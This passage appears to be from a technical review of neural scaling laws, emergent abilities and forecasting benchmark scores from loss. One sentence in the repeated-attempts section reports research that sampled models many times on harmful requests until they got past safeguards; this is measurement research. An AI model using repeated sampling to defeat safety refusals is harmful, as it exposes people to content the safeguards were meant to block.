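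The relation between the exponents is a stricter test because it has no adjustable constant. If the exponent for model size is α, the exponent for data should be α/(α+1), which is always smaller. Michaud and colleagues pointed out that Hoffmann's original constants agree with this slightly better than with equal exponents. The size exponent of 0.339 implies a data exponent of 0.253, and the fitted value was 0.285. But in the later refit, the size exponent of 0.348 implies a data exponent of 0.258, and the fitted value was 0.366.

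*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model predicts the exponent for size well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. The paper proposes a "Domino" model, in which a skill starts to form once an earlier one is complete. The number of learned skills then grows in proportion to training time, and the two exponents are equal.

Researchers have nevertheless found the picture useful. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters repeatedly on the same 100 to 400 million tokens. Larger models gained more from extra data, whereas Hoffmann's formula, which adds separate terms for size and data, implies that every model's loss falls by the same amount. A limit on the number of skills set by the scarcer resource would explain the difference, because a small model has no room for the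 skills in the extra data. A formula based on a softened version of this limit predicted held-out losses better than either Hoffmann's or Michaud's. This supports the idea of a bottleneck, which could exist even if skills were not discrete.

### Sudden steps during language-model training

The best-documented sudden step in language models is the formation of induction heads. An attention head is a part of a transformer that copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If a text contains the name "Vernon Dursley" and "Vernon" appears again, the head makes "Dursley" more likely. It relies on another head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token to the next one, so a one-layer model cannot form this mechanism.

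*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 transformers during training. It measured how much a model benefits from context by comparing the model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. In every model with more than one layer, most of this benefit appeared in a short period early in training, when the induction heads formed. The training loss has a visible bump at that point. Induction is useful in almost any text, which is probably why this step is visible in the total loss when later ones are not.

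When Olsson's group changed the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted to match. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced the benefit of context. For large models, the evidence that induction heads account for most of the benefit is mostly correlational, and the group does not consider it conclusive.

Later work examined the step in simpler settings. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) summarises the weights of a small transformer in 19 quantities. Only three grew large, and together they form an induction head. Training with just these three produced the same drop in loss, slightly sooner. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a network first learned to guess between the two labels in its context, then suddenly jumped to 99.99 per cent accuracy as induction heads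 formed.

Other steps don't show up in the average loss. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who found hidden breakthroughs by dividing a language model's loss among groups of examples.

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, studied the text a model generated during training. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, using five random seeds. The loss fell smoothly, but between about epochs 200 and 400 the average length of correctly spelled words rose from 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The variety of misspelled words peaked near epoch 250 and then fell sharply.

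Hong and Hong's main evidence for a phase transition is less convincing. They counted the correct words in each stretch of 21 words and divided the variance of this count by its mean. The ratio fell from about 1 to well below 1 for correct words, and did the opposite for incorrect ones. They interpret this as a change from random to regular usage. But if each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the ratio is 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect ones. As p rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the ratio therefore falls from 0.9 to 0.1 for correct words and rises from 0.1 to 0.9 for incorrect ones, without any change in regularity. The study also used a single model size, which is not enough to distinguish a phase transition from a crossover.

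A sudden improvement on a task may be the sum of gradual changes. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes networks that slowly build internal features while their performance stays poor, and then master the whole task at once. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that a sharp change in loss or accuracy need not correspond to an abrupt change in any one component. Learning can therefore be gradual inside the network even when performance on a task jumps, and the average over tasks can still improve smoothly.

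### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, offers a general account of why learning might proceed in steps. It applies to models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function. The linear network above is an example, since every pair of weights with a·b = s computes the same function.

The theory measures how much freedom a solution leaves the weights. Near a solution, the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill a volume that scales as ε^λ for small ε, where λ is the local learning coefficient. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) explains that λ is d/2 if the data fix all d weights. Every free direction lowers λ, and a low λ indicates a simple solution. For the two weights a and b, the settings with low loss form a strip along a curve,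 with a width proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2 instead of 1.

The theory's main results concern Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights according to how well it fits the data. With n examples, a setting remains plausible only if its loss is within about 1/n of the best nearby, which leaves a volume proportional to n^(−λ). The probability of a solution with loss L is therefore roughly proportional to e^(−nL)·n^(−λ), and the learner prefers the solution with the lowest value of

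n·L + λ·ln n.

The first term grows faster, so a simple but inaccurate solution is more probable when data is scarce, but a complex, accurate one overtakes it as data grows. Suppose the complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower and a λ 10 higher. The two are equally probable at about 9,100 examples. Between 8,600 and 9,640 examples, the odds go from 100 to 1 in favour of the simple solution to 100 to 1 against it. This rapid change resembles a material changing state at a first-order transition.

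Researchers can estimate λ for a trained network by letting its weights move randomly near the solution, at a temperature T that sets how far they move. The average rise in loss is then λT. If the data determine every weight, each one contributes T/2, the same as the average energy stored in a spring at temperature T. A change in λ during training can show that the network has reorganised even when its loss barely changes.

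However, networks learn by gradient descent, which the theorems do not cover. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) treats the link between λ and the stages of training as a hypothesis motivated by the Bayesian result. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested the theory on small models and recovered some known scaling laws, but also found clear deviations. In large language models, it is hard to check whether a change in λ marks a new mechanism, because researchers seldom know independently which mechanisms a model contains. Forecasting a step with the formula also requires knowing the loss and λ of a solution that the network has not yet found.

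### A power law from repeated attempts

Averaging can also produce a power law after a model has finished training. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, or about e^(−pk) when p is small, which falls exponentially with k. But Brown and colleagues found in 2024 that on sets of mathematics problems, the negative logarithm of the average success rate within k attempts falls as a power law in k. When failures are rare, this quantity nearly equals the average failure rate.

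Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the power law to the hardest problems. Suppose that for small p, the density of problems with success probability p is C·p^(b−1). The average failure rate is then

∫ C·p^(b−1)·e^(−pk) dp = C·Γ(b)·k^(−b),

where Γ(b) is a constant that depends only on b. The substitution x = pk shows why, since it moves every k outside the integral. In words, the problems still unsolved after k attempts are mostly those with p below about 1/k, and their share of the total is proportional to k^(−b).

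For example, if all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally common, b is 1 and the average failure rate after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1), which is 1 per cent after 99 attempts. At that point, a problem with p = 0.1 has a 0.003 per cent chance of still being unsolved, while one with p = 0.001 has a 91 per cent chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in k requires such a density near zero. They confirmed the exponential decline on individual problems by testing Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems and leading models of the time on 159 harmful requests, where success meant getting past the model's safeguards. Their account also explains why one version of Llama 3 was an exception, with a failure rate that fell faster than any power law. Every request had succeeded within the available attempts, so there was no tail of very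 hard cases.

Researchers can use the distribution of p for forecasting. In tests on artificial data with a known exponent, estimating b from this distribution gave about one-tenth the error of fitting a line to the average curve. But the exponent depends on which problems the benchmark's designers included, so it is not a property of the model alone. If a model cannot solve some problems, its average failure rate must eventually level off, and a curve from too few attempts does not show this.

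### Forecasting one ability from the total

The same calculation shows that a power law in the total loss is compatible with both sudden and gradual learning of individual skills. If skills occur with the frequencies p_k that Michaud's group assumed, but the excess loss on each skill shrinks gradually, as e^(−p_k·t) over training time t, then the total falls as t^(−α/(α+1)). The group derived the same exponent for skills learned in a single step.

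The overall loss also doesn't show when a model learns a particular skill. If a skill helps with one token in a million and lowers the loss on those tokens by 5, the average loss falls by 0.000005, far less than the usual difference between two training runs of the same model. The skill could still matter greatly to someone who uses the model for it.

Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting an ability from how often it would help to predict the training text. This would have worked roughly on their artificial task, since a subtask ten times rarer took about 6.5 times as long to learn. For a real ability, a forecaster would have to identify the skills it requires, estimate how often each is useful, and know which ones depend on others. Although the loss curve is the same either way, the ability should improve gradually as models grow if those skills are spread widely along the list, and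 appear abruptly if they lie close together.

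## Whether new abilities appear suddenly as models grow

Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether language models gain abilities abruptly as they grow, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. The disagreement is partly about how to score a model's answers and partly about the meaning of "emergent", a word that AI researchers took from physics.

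### From "More Is Different" to emergent abilities

In "More Is Different" (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson argued that large systems can have properties that nobody could predict even from exact knowledge of their parts. McKenzie defines an emergent property as one that a system has but its parts lack. His example is gold, which is shiny although a single gold atom is not. Physicists often associate emergence with discontinuities, but McKenzie notes that nobody has shown a discontinuity to be either necessary or sufficient for it.

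Wei, Tay and colleagues cite Anderson's essay in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) but define emergence differently. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. This definition compares large systems with small ones, whereas Anderson compared a whole with its parts. The paper calls the onset of an ability a phase transition, meaning a dramatic change that smaller systems would not have revealed. A physicist would also require the change to become singular as the system's size goes to infinity.

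Wei's group collected published results on eight tasks, including arithmetic, unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and the MMLU exam questions. In each case the model saw a few worked examples and then a new problem. Smaller models scored near chance, while the largest scored well above it. On a task about the meaning of words in context, GPT-3 scored at chance even with 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, but Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters, without the major changes they had suggested.

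The size at which an ability appears also depends on the model family. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and Google's LaMDA with 137 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason.

Most of the curves rest on very few models. The last column below comes from the training budgets that Wei's group lists.

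| Model family | Number of sizes | Compute of the largest model relative to the second largest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 8 | 14 times |
| LaMDA | 13 | 5 times |
| Gopher | 4 | 43 times |
| Chinchilla | 4 | 66 times |
| PaLM | 3 | 9 times |

Gopher and Chinchilla models with 7 billion parameters scored about 25 per cent on MMLU, about what guessing would score. The next larger models, Gopher with 280 billion parameters and Chinchilla with 70 billion, scored 60 per cent or more. The graph has no points between these sizes, so the scores could have risen steadily across the gap. LaMDA's curves have more data points, and its arithmetic scores also stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute before they rose.

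Deciding which curves count as emergent also requires judgement. Two members of Wei's group sorted 210 tasks from the large public collection BIG-Bench by looking at their curves. They classed a periodic table task as smoothly improving, but a later paper used it as an example of a published emergent ability.

### The arithmetic of all-or-nothing scores

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the apparent jumps in ability come from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p. If errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability p^10. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the score rises from 0.1 to 35 per cent. A model that steadily improves on each token can therefore seem to acquire an ability suddenly.

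To connect this to model size, they assumed that the loss on each token of the answer falls as a power law, (c/N)^α, where N is the number of parameters and c is a constant. Since the loss is −log p, the probability of getting all n tokens right is

accuracy ≈ exp( −n·(c/N)^α ).

This formula fits one of the best-known examples of a jump. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) quotes scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent on three-digit addition for models with about 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. If we use GPT-3's figure of 6.7 billion parameters for the smallest model, the first two scores give an exponent of 0.91, and the formula predicts 79 per cent for the third. The agreement is partly luck, because the rounding of the first score alone allows predictions from 71 to 87 per cent. But someone who knew the formula could have used the first two scores,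 which both looked like failure, to predict a large improvement.

In the formula, a larger n has the same effect as a larger c, so a longer answer shifts the curve towards larger models without making it steeper on a logarithmic axis. Raising accuracy from 10 to 90 per cent always requires increasing N by a factor of about 22^(1/α). This is 31 for an exponent of 0.9, but about 7,000 for 0.348, the refitted Chinchilla exponent for average text. All-or-nothing scoring therefore produces a conspicuous jump only if the loss on the task itself falls much faster than the average loss, and the formula doesn't explain why it would.

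### Rescoring the published results

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the four GPT-3 family models that OpenAI then offered to the public. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When only a fully correct answer counted, scores on answers of four or five digits rose suddenly with model size. The researchers then scored the same answers by edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct them, and this score improved smoothly.

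They also used more test questions. A model that is right once in 1,000 attempts has a 90 per cent chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test, so a short test can make a weak ability look absent. With enough questions, even the smallest model did better than chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as the formula implies.

For most other models, only published scores were available. The abilities that Wei had labelled emergent appeared under only four of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, and two of those four accounted for more than 92 per cent of them. One of the two gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option in a multiple-choice question. The 92 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use these two metrics. If most do, the two metrics would account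 for most emergent abilities even if the choice of metric made no difference.

Schaeffer's group avoided this problem by rescoring the same multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA had shown a jump. They used the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities, and the jumps disappeared. The group also warned that chance alone could produce some jumps, since 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families give about 88,000 combinations to search.

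Finally, the researchers deliberately created jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any. Small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs made steadily smaller errors as they grew, but the number of photographs with an error below a fixed cutoff rose abruptly. Networks that classify handwritten characters showed a similar jump when the researchers gave credit only if every character in a group was right.

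The image experiments show that a scoring rule can make steady progress look like a jump, but they don't show that this happened for every ability on Wei's list. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, Schaeffer attributes the apparent emergence entirely to the choice of metric. The research paper is more cautious, and its list of limitations includes the possibility that language models have genuine emergent abilities.

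### Jumps that remain under other scores

For many purposes, the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. For example, a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want, and that human judgement may also have thresholds.

A smooth metric can also measure the wrong thing. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 10 + 11. The answers 22 and 11 each have one wrong digit, so they have the same edit distance from 21, but 22 is off by 1 and 11 is off by 10. A model could improve its edit distance by learning how answers usually look, without getting better at addition.

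Some jumps remain when models receive partial credit. Wei's group examined three tasks with every metric that BIG-Bench provides and found a jump with all of them. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, lists translation from French and transliteration of phonetic symbols among such cases. Schaeffer's group replies that some partial-credit metrics are far from linear. BLEU, for example, averages the matches for single words and for runs of two, three and four words. If each word is right with probability p, BLEU is roughly p^2.5, which rises from 18 to 77 per cent as p goes from 0.5 to 0.9. This distorts the trend much less than p^10 does, so a jump in BLEU from near zero is harder to attribute to the metric.

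A different problem with the Brier score is that an overconfident model can improve its score just by becoming less confident, without learning anything about the answers. On a question with four options, a model that picks one at random and is certain of it has an average score of 1.5, where lower is better. If it instead gave each option a probability of 25 per cent, its score would be 0.75. Wei's group found that larger LaMDA models assigned less extreme probabilities, which lowered their loss on wrong options as well as right ones. This may account for some of LaMDA's smooth improvement on the Brier score.

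Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested them throughout training on 12 sets of tasks. Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the sets, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese equivalent, and mathematical word problems in both languages), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose gradually.

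For the two sets of exam questions, Du's group also measured the probability the model gave to the right option, which stayed at chance until the same loss threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but only towards 0.75, the value for uniform guessing. The group therefore proposed calling an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it.

The curves from Du's group bend sharply at the threshold instead of jumping, and scores then climb slowly. A smooth curve that starts out very flat would look much the same. The value of 2.2 applies only to one training corpus and one way of dividing text into tokens. The new definition does not make an ability easier to predict, because nobody can determine the threshold from models that have not reached it.

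It is unclear why four such different sets of tasks share a threshold. Du and colleagues suggest that these tasks are harder than the other eight. For the exam questions, models may first have to learn the multiple-choice format, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because one of the eight sets that improved from the start is a reading test with a similar format.

### Training runs that split into two groups

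Almost all of these curves use one trained model per size, so they don't show how much a second training run would have differed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small transformers of each size on addition, changing only the random seed. The networks learned from numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the scores fell into two groups because some networks could handle the longer numbers and others could not.

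An average over such networks can hide a jump. Suppose every run scores either 5 or 95 per cent. If the share of successful runs rises smoothly from 20 to 80 per cent as the networks grow, the average rises smoothly from 23 to 77 per cent, although no run scores in that range. In Zhao's experiments, the most common score jumped at a certain size while the average rose more gradually. On a related counting task, results from one run per size could show either a jump or steady progress, depending on the random seeds.

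The first successful runs appeared at much smaller sizes than the jump in the most common score. No single-layer network could handle the longer numbers, however wide it was. Successful runs first appeared at three layers when the group varied depth, and at two attention heads per layer when it varied width. They appeared abruptly, but most runs at these sizes still failed. A researcher with one run per size would probably have far overestimated the minimum size needed for the ability.

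Zhao and colleagues also measured the largest loss on any token of the answer, which changes continuously with the network's probabilities. The networks still formed two groups, so the split was not a product of all-or-nothing scoring.

Training large models from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so the group approximated this with Qwen2.5, a family of published language models. They replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random weights and retrained the models on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most of the 80 runs of a model with 0.5 billion parameters scored near zero. At 10 per cent, some runs scored near zero and others scored 25 per cent or more. Above 20 per cent, all runs performed at or above chance. A model with 1.5 billion parameters consistently performed at or above chance with only 10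 per cent MMLU questions.

The loss on the MMLU questions also split into two groups, though the training loss did not. A statistical test put the chance of such a split arising from a single group below 1 in 1,000. But the runs that scored near zero had failed to produce a valid choice, so the split mostly reflects whether a model learned to answer in the right format. Partly retraining a model may also produce more failures than training one from scratch.

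These results count against both sides of the dispute. Individual networks can make real jumps even on a continuous metric, so better metrics don't always remove them. But the size at which a jump appears can depend on chance, and smaller networks may also be able to learn the task. Forecasting an ability would therefore require both the probability that a training run succeeds and the score of a successful run.

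### A transition derived from percolation

Lubana and colleagues tried to use the structure of the data to derive when an ability would appear. They trained transformers on an artificial language with a fixed grammar and rules about which words can go together, so that a man can walk but a telephone cannot. Hardly any sentence appeared twice in training, so, unlike in grokking, the networks did not first memorise the training set. Performance on several narrow tasks rose suddenly at about the point when a network had learned the grammar and the rules.

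The group compared this to percolation, in which coloured squares on a grid join into one large cluster. In their version, each combination in the training text links a thing to a property. Once there are enough links, one cluster contains a substantial share of all things and properties. By analogy, the network then has a chain of examples connecting most things to most properties, even when a particular pair never appears together in the text.

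A standard calculation for random graphs gives the threshold. Suppose that there are n things and m properties, and that each possible link is present with probability q. A thing has mq properties on average, and each of these leads to about nq other things. A cluster can keep growing only if each thing leads to more than one other, so the threshold is at mq·nq = 1, or

q = 1/√(nm).

With n things and m properties, a large cluster forms after about √(nm) links. For 1,000 things and 4,000 properties, that is about 2,000 of the 4 million possible links. Quadrupling the number of properties only doubles the number of links needed.

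Experiments can refute a model of this kind because it predicts how the onset should move when an experimenter changes the language. Lubana and colleagues report that their percolation model predicts the shift they observed. The model also has the elements of a phase transition: a control parameter (the amount of data), an order parameter (the share of points in the largest cluster), and a change that becomes sharper as the numbers of things and properties grow.

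But the sharp transition occurs in the graph, and it applies to the network's behaviour only by analogy. The experiments also varied the amount of data, not the size of the network, so they do not directly explain Wei's curves. To apply the theory to a real language model, researchers would have to know which structure in the text an ability depends on. Lubana's group expects a predictive theory to be possible only in some cases.

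### Model size as control parameter or system size

Finite-size scaling needs both a control parameter and a system size. Wei's graphs have model size on the horizontal axis, where a graph for a magnet would have temperature, and they have no variable that corresponds to the magnet's size.

In statistical physics, a true phase transition occurs only in the limit of infinite system size. If the number of parameters is the system size, an ability that appears at 13 billion parameters therefore cannot be a phase transition. The number of parameters could instead be the control parameter, but then another quantity has to serve as the system size and grow, such as the number of digits in a sum or the number of facts in a test.

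Arithmetic would allow such a test. Researchers could measure accuracy against model size for sums of increasing length, shift the curves so that their midpoints coincide, and check whether they become steeper. Schaeffer's formula predicts that they do not, because accuracy depends only on the ratio of N to n^(1/α), and the curves for all answer lengths therefore have the same shape once N is divided by n^(1/α). This scaling collapse without sharpening means that the formula describes a crossover. Curves that became steeper with length would be evidence for something more than a crossover. Schaeffer's group tested answers of up to five digits, but on only four models, which are too few to measure how steep a curve is.

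The two groups of runs in Zhao's experiments resemble the coexisting phases of a first-order transition. A physicist would next check whether the range of network sizes that produces both groups narrows as the task grows. Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

Most abilities also lack a suitable order parameter. Lubana and colleagues argue that it should measure a structure the model has learned and many tasks depend on, such as the grammar of a language. An accuracy score on one benchmark does not show whether such a structure exists. They would therefore call an ability emergent only if performance on several tasks improves together when the model learns that structure.

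### New variables instead of surprising curves

Krakauer and colleagues, of the Santa Fe Institute for complexity science, argue that a sudden or surprising improvement with scale suggests emergence but is not enough to establish it. They take the "different" in Anderson's title to mean new variables that describe a system in bulk and allow predictions without the microscopic details. A theory of fluids, for example, uses pressure and total mass and ignores the positions of molecules. Such a description does not require any abrupt change.

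They list five signs of emergence and expect at least some of them to be present:

- adding components produces a new organization that has a simpler description
- a rapid change, such as a phase transition, produces such an organization
- the system compresses information internally and uses the compressed form
- it finds a new set of basic elements from which it can build up the data
- what it has learned for one task helps it with others

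They also object to calling "scale" a control parameter. Temperature is a single number, but scaling up a language model adds many interdependent weights and usually more training text, whose content matters as well as its amount. A crystal gets its properties from simple atoms following simple rules, while a language model takes in a great deal of knowledge from its training data. If training has in effect programmed an ability into the model, they see little reason to call it emergent. A program may work only once its last part is in place, and its performance then jumps without any new kind of organization.

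By this standard, a claim of emergence also needs evidence from inside the network. A network trained on moves in the board game Othello formed an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues regard this as a possible case of emergence, although it involved no increase in scale. They are unsure because a later study described the representation as a collection of separate rules of thumb, and because there was only weak evidence that the network used it to choose legal moves. The small networks that learn modular addition by placing numbers on circles seem to be a clearer case, since a few frequencies describe what thousands of weights do.

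Havlík (2025) takes the opposite view in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, arguing that language models' abilities are emergent because they belong to the network as a whole and nobody can derive them from the behaviour of individual neurons, even though each neuron follows simple rules. His sense of "emergent" is close to McKenzie's definition, but it applies to almost everything a network does, including abilities that improve smoothly and predictably, so it doesn't help predict which abilities will appear without warning.

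Krakauer and colleagues' stricter definition has a similar limitation for anyone concerned about dangerous abilities. If a model suddenly became able to carry out a cyberattack because it had learned the last missing step, the ability would not count as emergent under their definition, but the model's developers would be just as surprised.

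## Predicting task scores from loss

A neural scaling law predicts a model's loss, but developers and regulators usually want to know what the model will be able to do. Forecasters therefore use fitted curves to extrapolate the loss from small models to a large one, then to convert the predicted loss into a test score. Each curve adds error, and the conversion can magnify any error in the predicted loss.

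### From compute to a score

Take a test whose questions have four options. A forecaster measures the average loss of several small models on the right answers, ℓ, and finds that it falls with training compute C as

ℓ = 2·(C/10^20)^(−0.1).

Since the loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, a model typically gives the right answer a probability of p = e^(−ℓ). The last step converts this into a score. Forecasters usually choose an S-shaped curve, which they can write in terms of p or ℓ, such as

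score = 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + e^(8(ℓ − 1.2))).

The score starts at 25 per cent, the result of guessing, and is halfway from there to perfect when the loss is 1.2. The number 8 sets the steepness. With these invented constants, the chain gives:

| Compute | Loss ℓ | Probability p | Score | Score if ℓ is off by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.00 | 14% | 25.1% | 25.1 to 25.2% |
| 10^22 | 1.26 | 28% | 53% | 47 to 61% |
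| 10^23 | 1.00 | 37% | 87% | 82 to 91% |

An error of 0.05 in the loss hardly changes the forecast score at 10^20 operations, but at 10^22 it moves the forecast by about 7 percentage points in either direction. An exponent of 0.09 instead of 0.10 would lower the forecast at 10^22 from 53 to 46 per cent.

On the flat part of the curve, every model trained with 10^20 operations or fewer scores within 0.2 points of guessing. Luck alone typically moves a score by 1.4 points on a test with 1,000 questions, so these scores provide almost no information about where the curve will rise.

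Little of this chain comes from physics. Forecasters fit the power law's constants to data, and the S-curve comes from logistic regression, a standard statistical method for quantities between 0 and 1. They use the S-curve because it fits, although it has the same shape as the magnetization of a cold block of spins in a weak field.

Both problems occur in real models. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how a family of language models called Delphi would score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The largest Delphi model, trained with 10^23 operations, solved about 26 per cent of them. A chain fitted only to smaller Delphi models predicted almost zero, because nearly all of those models scored near zero. Adding eleven stronger models from elsewhere corrected the S-curve but did not fix the forecast, because the largest model was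 close to the curve's steepest point, where small errors in the predicted loss led to large errors in the score. A developer training the strongest model yet would have no stronger models to add.

### Ladders of small models

The data for these curves usually come from a ladder, a series of small models of increasing size that share a design and training method. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a ladder that used about 1 per cent as much compute as the two models they wanted to forecast, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. They predicted the loss on each test's answers from model size and the amount of training data, then converted it into a score with an S-curve. On four multiple-choice tests, the forecasts for both models were within 2 points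 of the actual scores. The errors were larger on tests whose scores fluctuated more during training.

Later chains work in much the same way. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes one that uses a separate curve for each of 17 tests and averages them to forecast the score on a larger collection called CORE. For a model left out of every fit, the chain predicted 38.4 per cent, and the model scored 38.7. This accuracy does not carry over to any single test, because errors on individual tests can cancel in the average and the researchers had selected the 17 tests beforehand.

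Some forecasters use the loss on general text instead of the loss on the answers. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* reports that a power law relates the two losses once a constant is subtracted from each, and that the relation held at 20 times the compute used to fit it. But the relation depends on the training data. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models with the same loss have the same abilities, even if their architectures or tokenizers differ, as long as they learned from the same data.

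When models are trained on different data, the relation between loss and task score also depends on the text used to measure the loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, both groups of models followed the same curve when the loss was measured on C4, but the models trained on C4 seemed much better at the same loss when it was measured on program code. On a conversational question-answering test, changing the text used to measure the loss reversed which training collection looked better.

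### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

A model answers a multiple-choice question correctly if it gives the right option a higher probability than every wrong one. Predicting its score therefore requires information about the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the loss on the right one.

Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 5 per cent and the most tempting wrong answer 4 per cent, with the rest going to text that is not among the options. A larger model, which is better at predicting text on the subject, gives them 10 and 12 per cent. The loss on the right answer has fallen from 3.0 to 2.3, but the larger model gets the question wrong.

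Schaeffer and colleagues identified this as a general obstacle in 2024, after studying five model families and twelve multiple-choice tests. The log-probability of the right answer was closely related to compute. The relation weakened as they converted the log-probability to a probability, then compared that with the probabilities of the wrong options, and finally recorded only whether the answer was right. Predicting the score requires knowing how the probabilities of particular wrong options change with scale on each question, and an average over all questions does not contain this information.

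The obstacle is smaller within one series of models. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that an S-shaped function of the loss on the right answer explained more than 95 per cent of the variation in scores across their models. The probabilities of right and wrong options likely change together in a regular way when the data and design stay the same.

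Even so, a close fit between loss and score does not guarantee a good forecast, because the forecaster also has to predict the loss. The relation also may not hold across model families. On a set of very hard questions, van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven weak models from several families by their loss on correct solutions, and the ranking was no better than chance. The questions were not multiple-choice, so wrong options cannot be the only reason why loss sometimes fails to predict score.

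### How often scores follow a trend

Lourie and colleagues also asked how often scores follow a simple trend at all. They reused results on 46 tests from Gadre and colleagues, who had trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters for *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*. A test counted as predictable if its scores lay close to a simple curve such as

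y = a·e^(cx) + b,

where x is the loss on unseen text. Only 18 of the 46 tests did, or 39 per cent. On the others, scores got worse as the loss improved, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose steeply. Gadre's group had still been able to predict the average error over many tests from experiments with one-twentieth of the compute, which is possible because irregularities in individual tests partly cancel.

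The figure of 39 per cent is not a fixed limit on what can be forecast. It excludes tests with steep S-curves, although a forecaster with enough data on the rising part could extend the curve. Some tests may also have looked irregular because the models were too weak or too similar. A second group had also used ten of the tests, and three of these showed a different trend in its study. One of the three, a set of yes-or-no questions, had no visible trend in that study because the group's models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues suggest that better methods might make scores more predictable.

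Krajewski and colleagues soon reported better results by leaving out the loss altogether. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, kept the number of tokens per parameter at 20, and fitted

−log Q = A/C^α

to twelve tests. Here Q is the score, rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 1. If ten times as much compute raises Q from 10 to 30 per cent, for example, the next two tenfold increases should raise it to 53 and 72 per cent.

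They fitted the formula to runs with up to 6×10^21 operations and used it to predict scores for runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on a science test to 5.6 on GSM8K. In a comparison with two methods that first predict the loss and then predict the score from it, the direct formula was off by 1.5 points on average and the two-step methods by 4.4 and 4.7. The group attributes the difference to the second step amplifying errors in the predicted loss.

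Bhagia and colleagues had chosen the two-step method because they thought the standard power laws for loss could not model task scores accurately. The two groups may disagree partly because they extrapolated over different ranges. The ladder's forecasts covered roughly a hundredfold increase in compute. Krajewski's group also left out runs that scored within 5 points of guessing. Direct fits need models that have already begun to succeed at the task. On GSM8K, an S-curve fitted directly to Delphi scores was still 12 points too low when the fit included models with a tenth of the target's compute.

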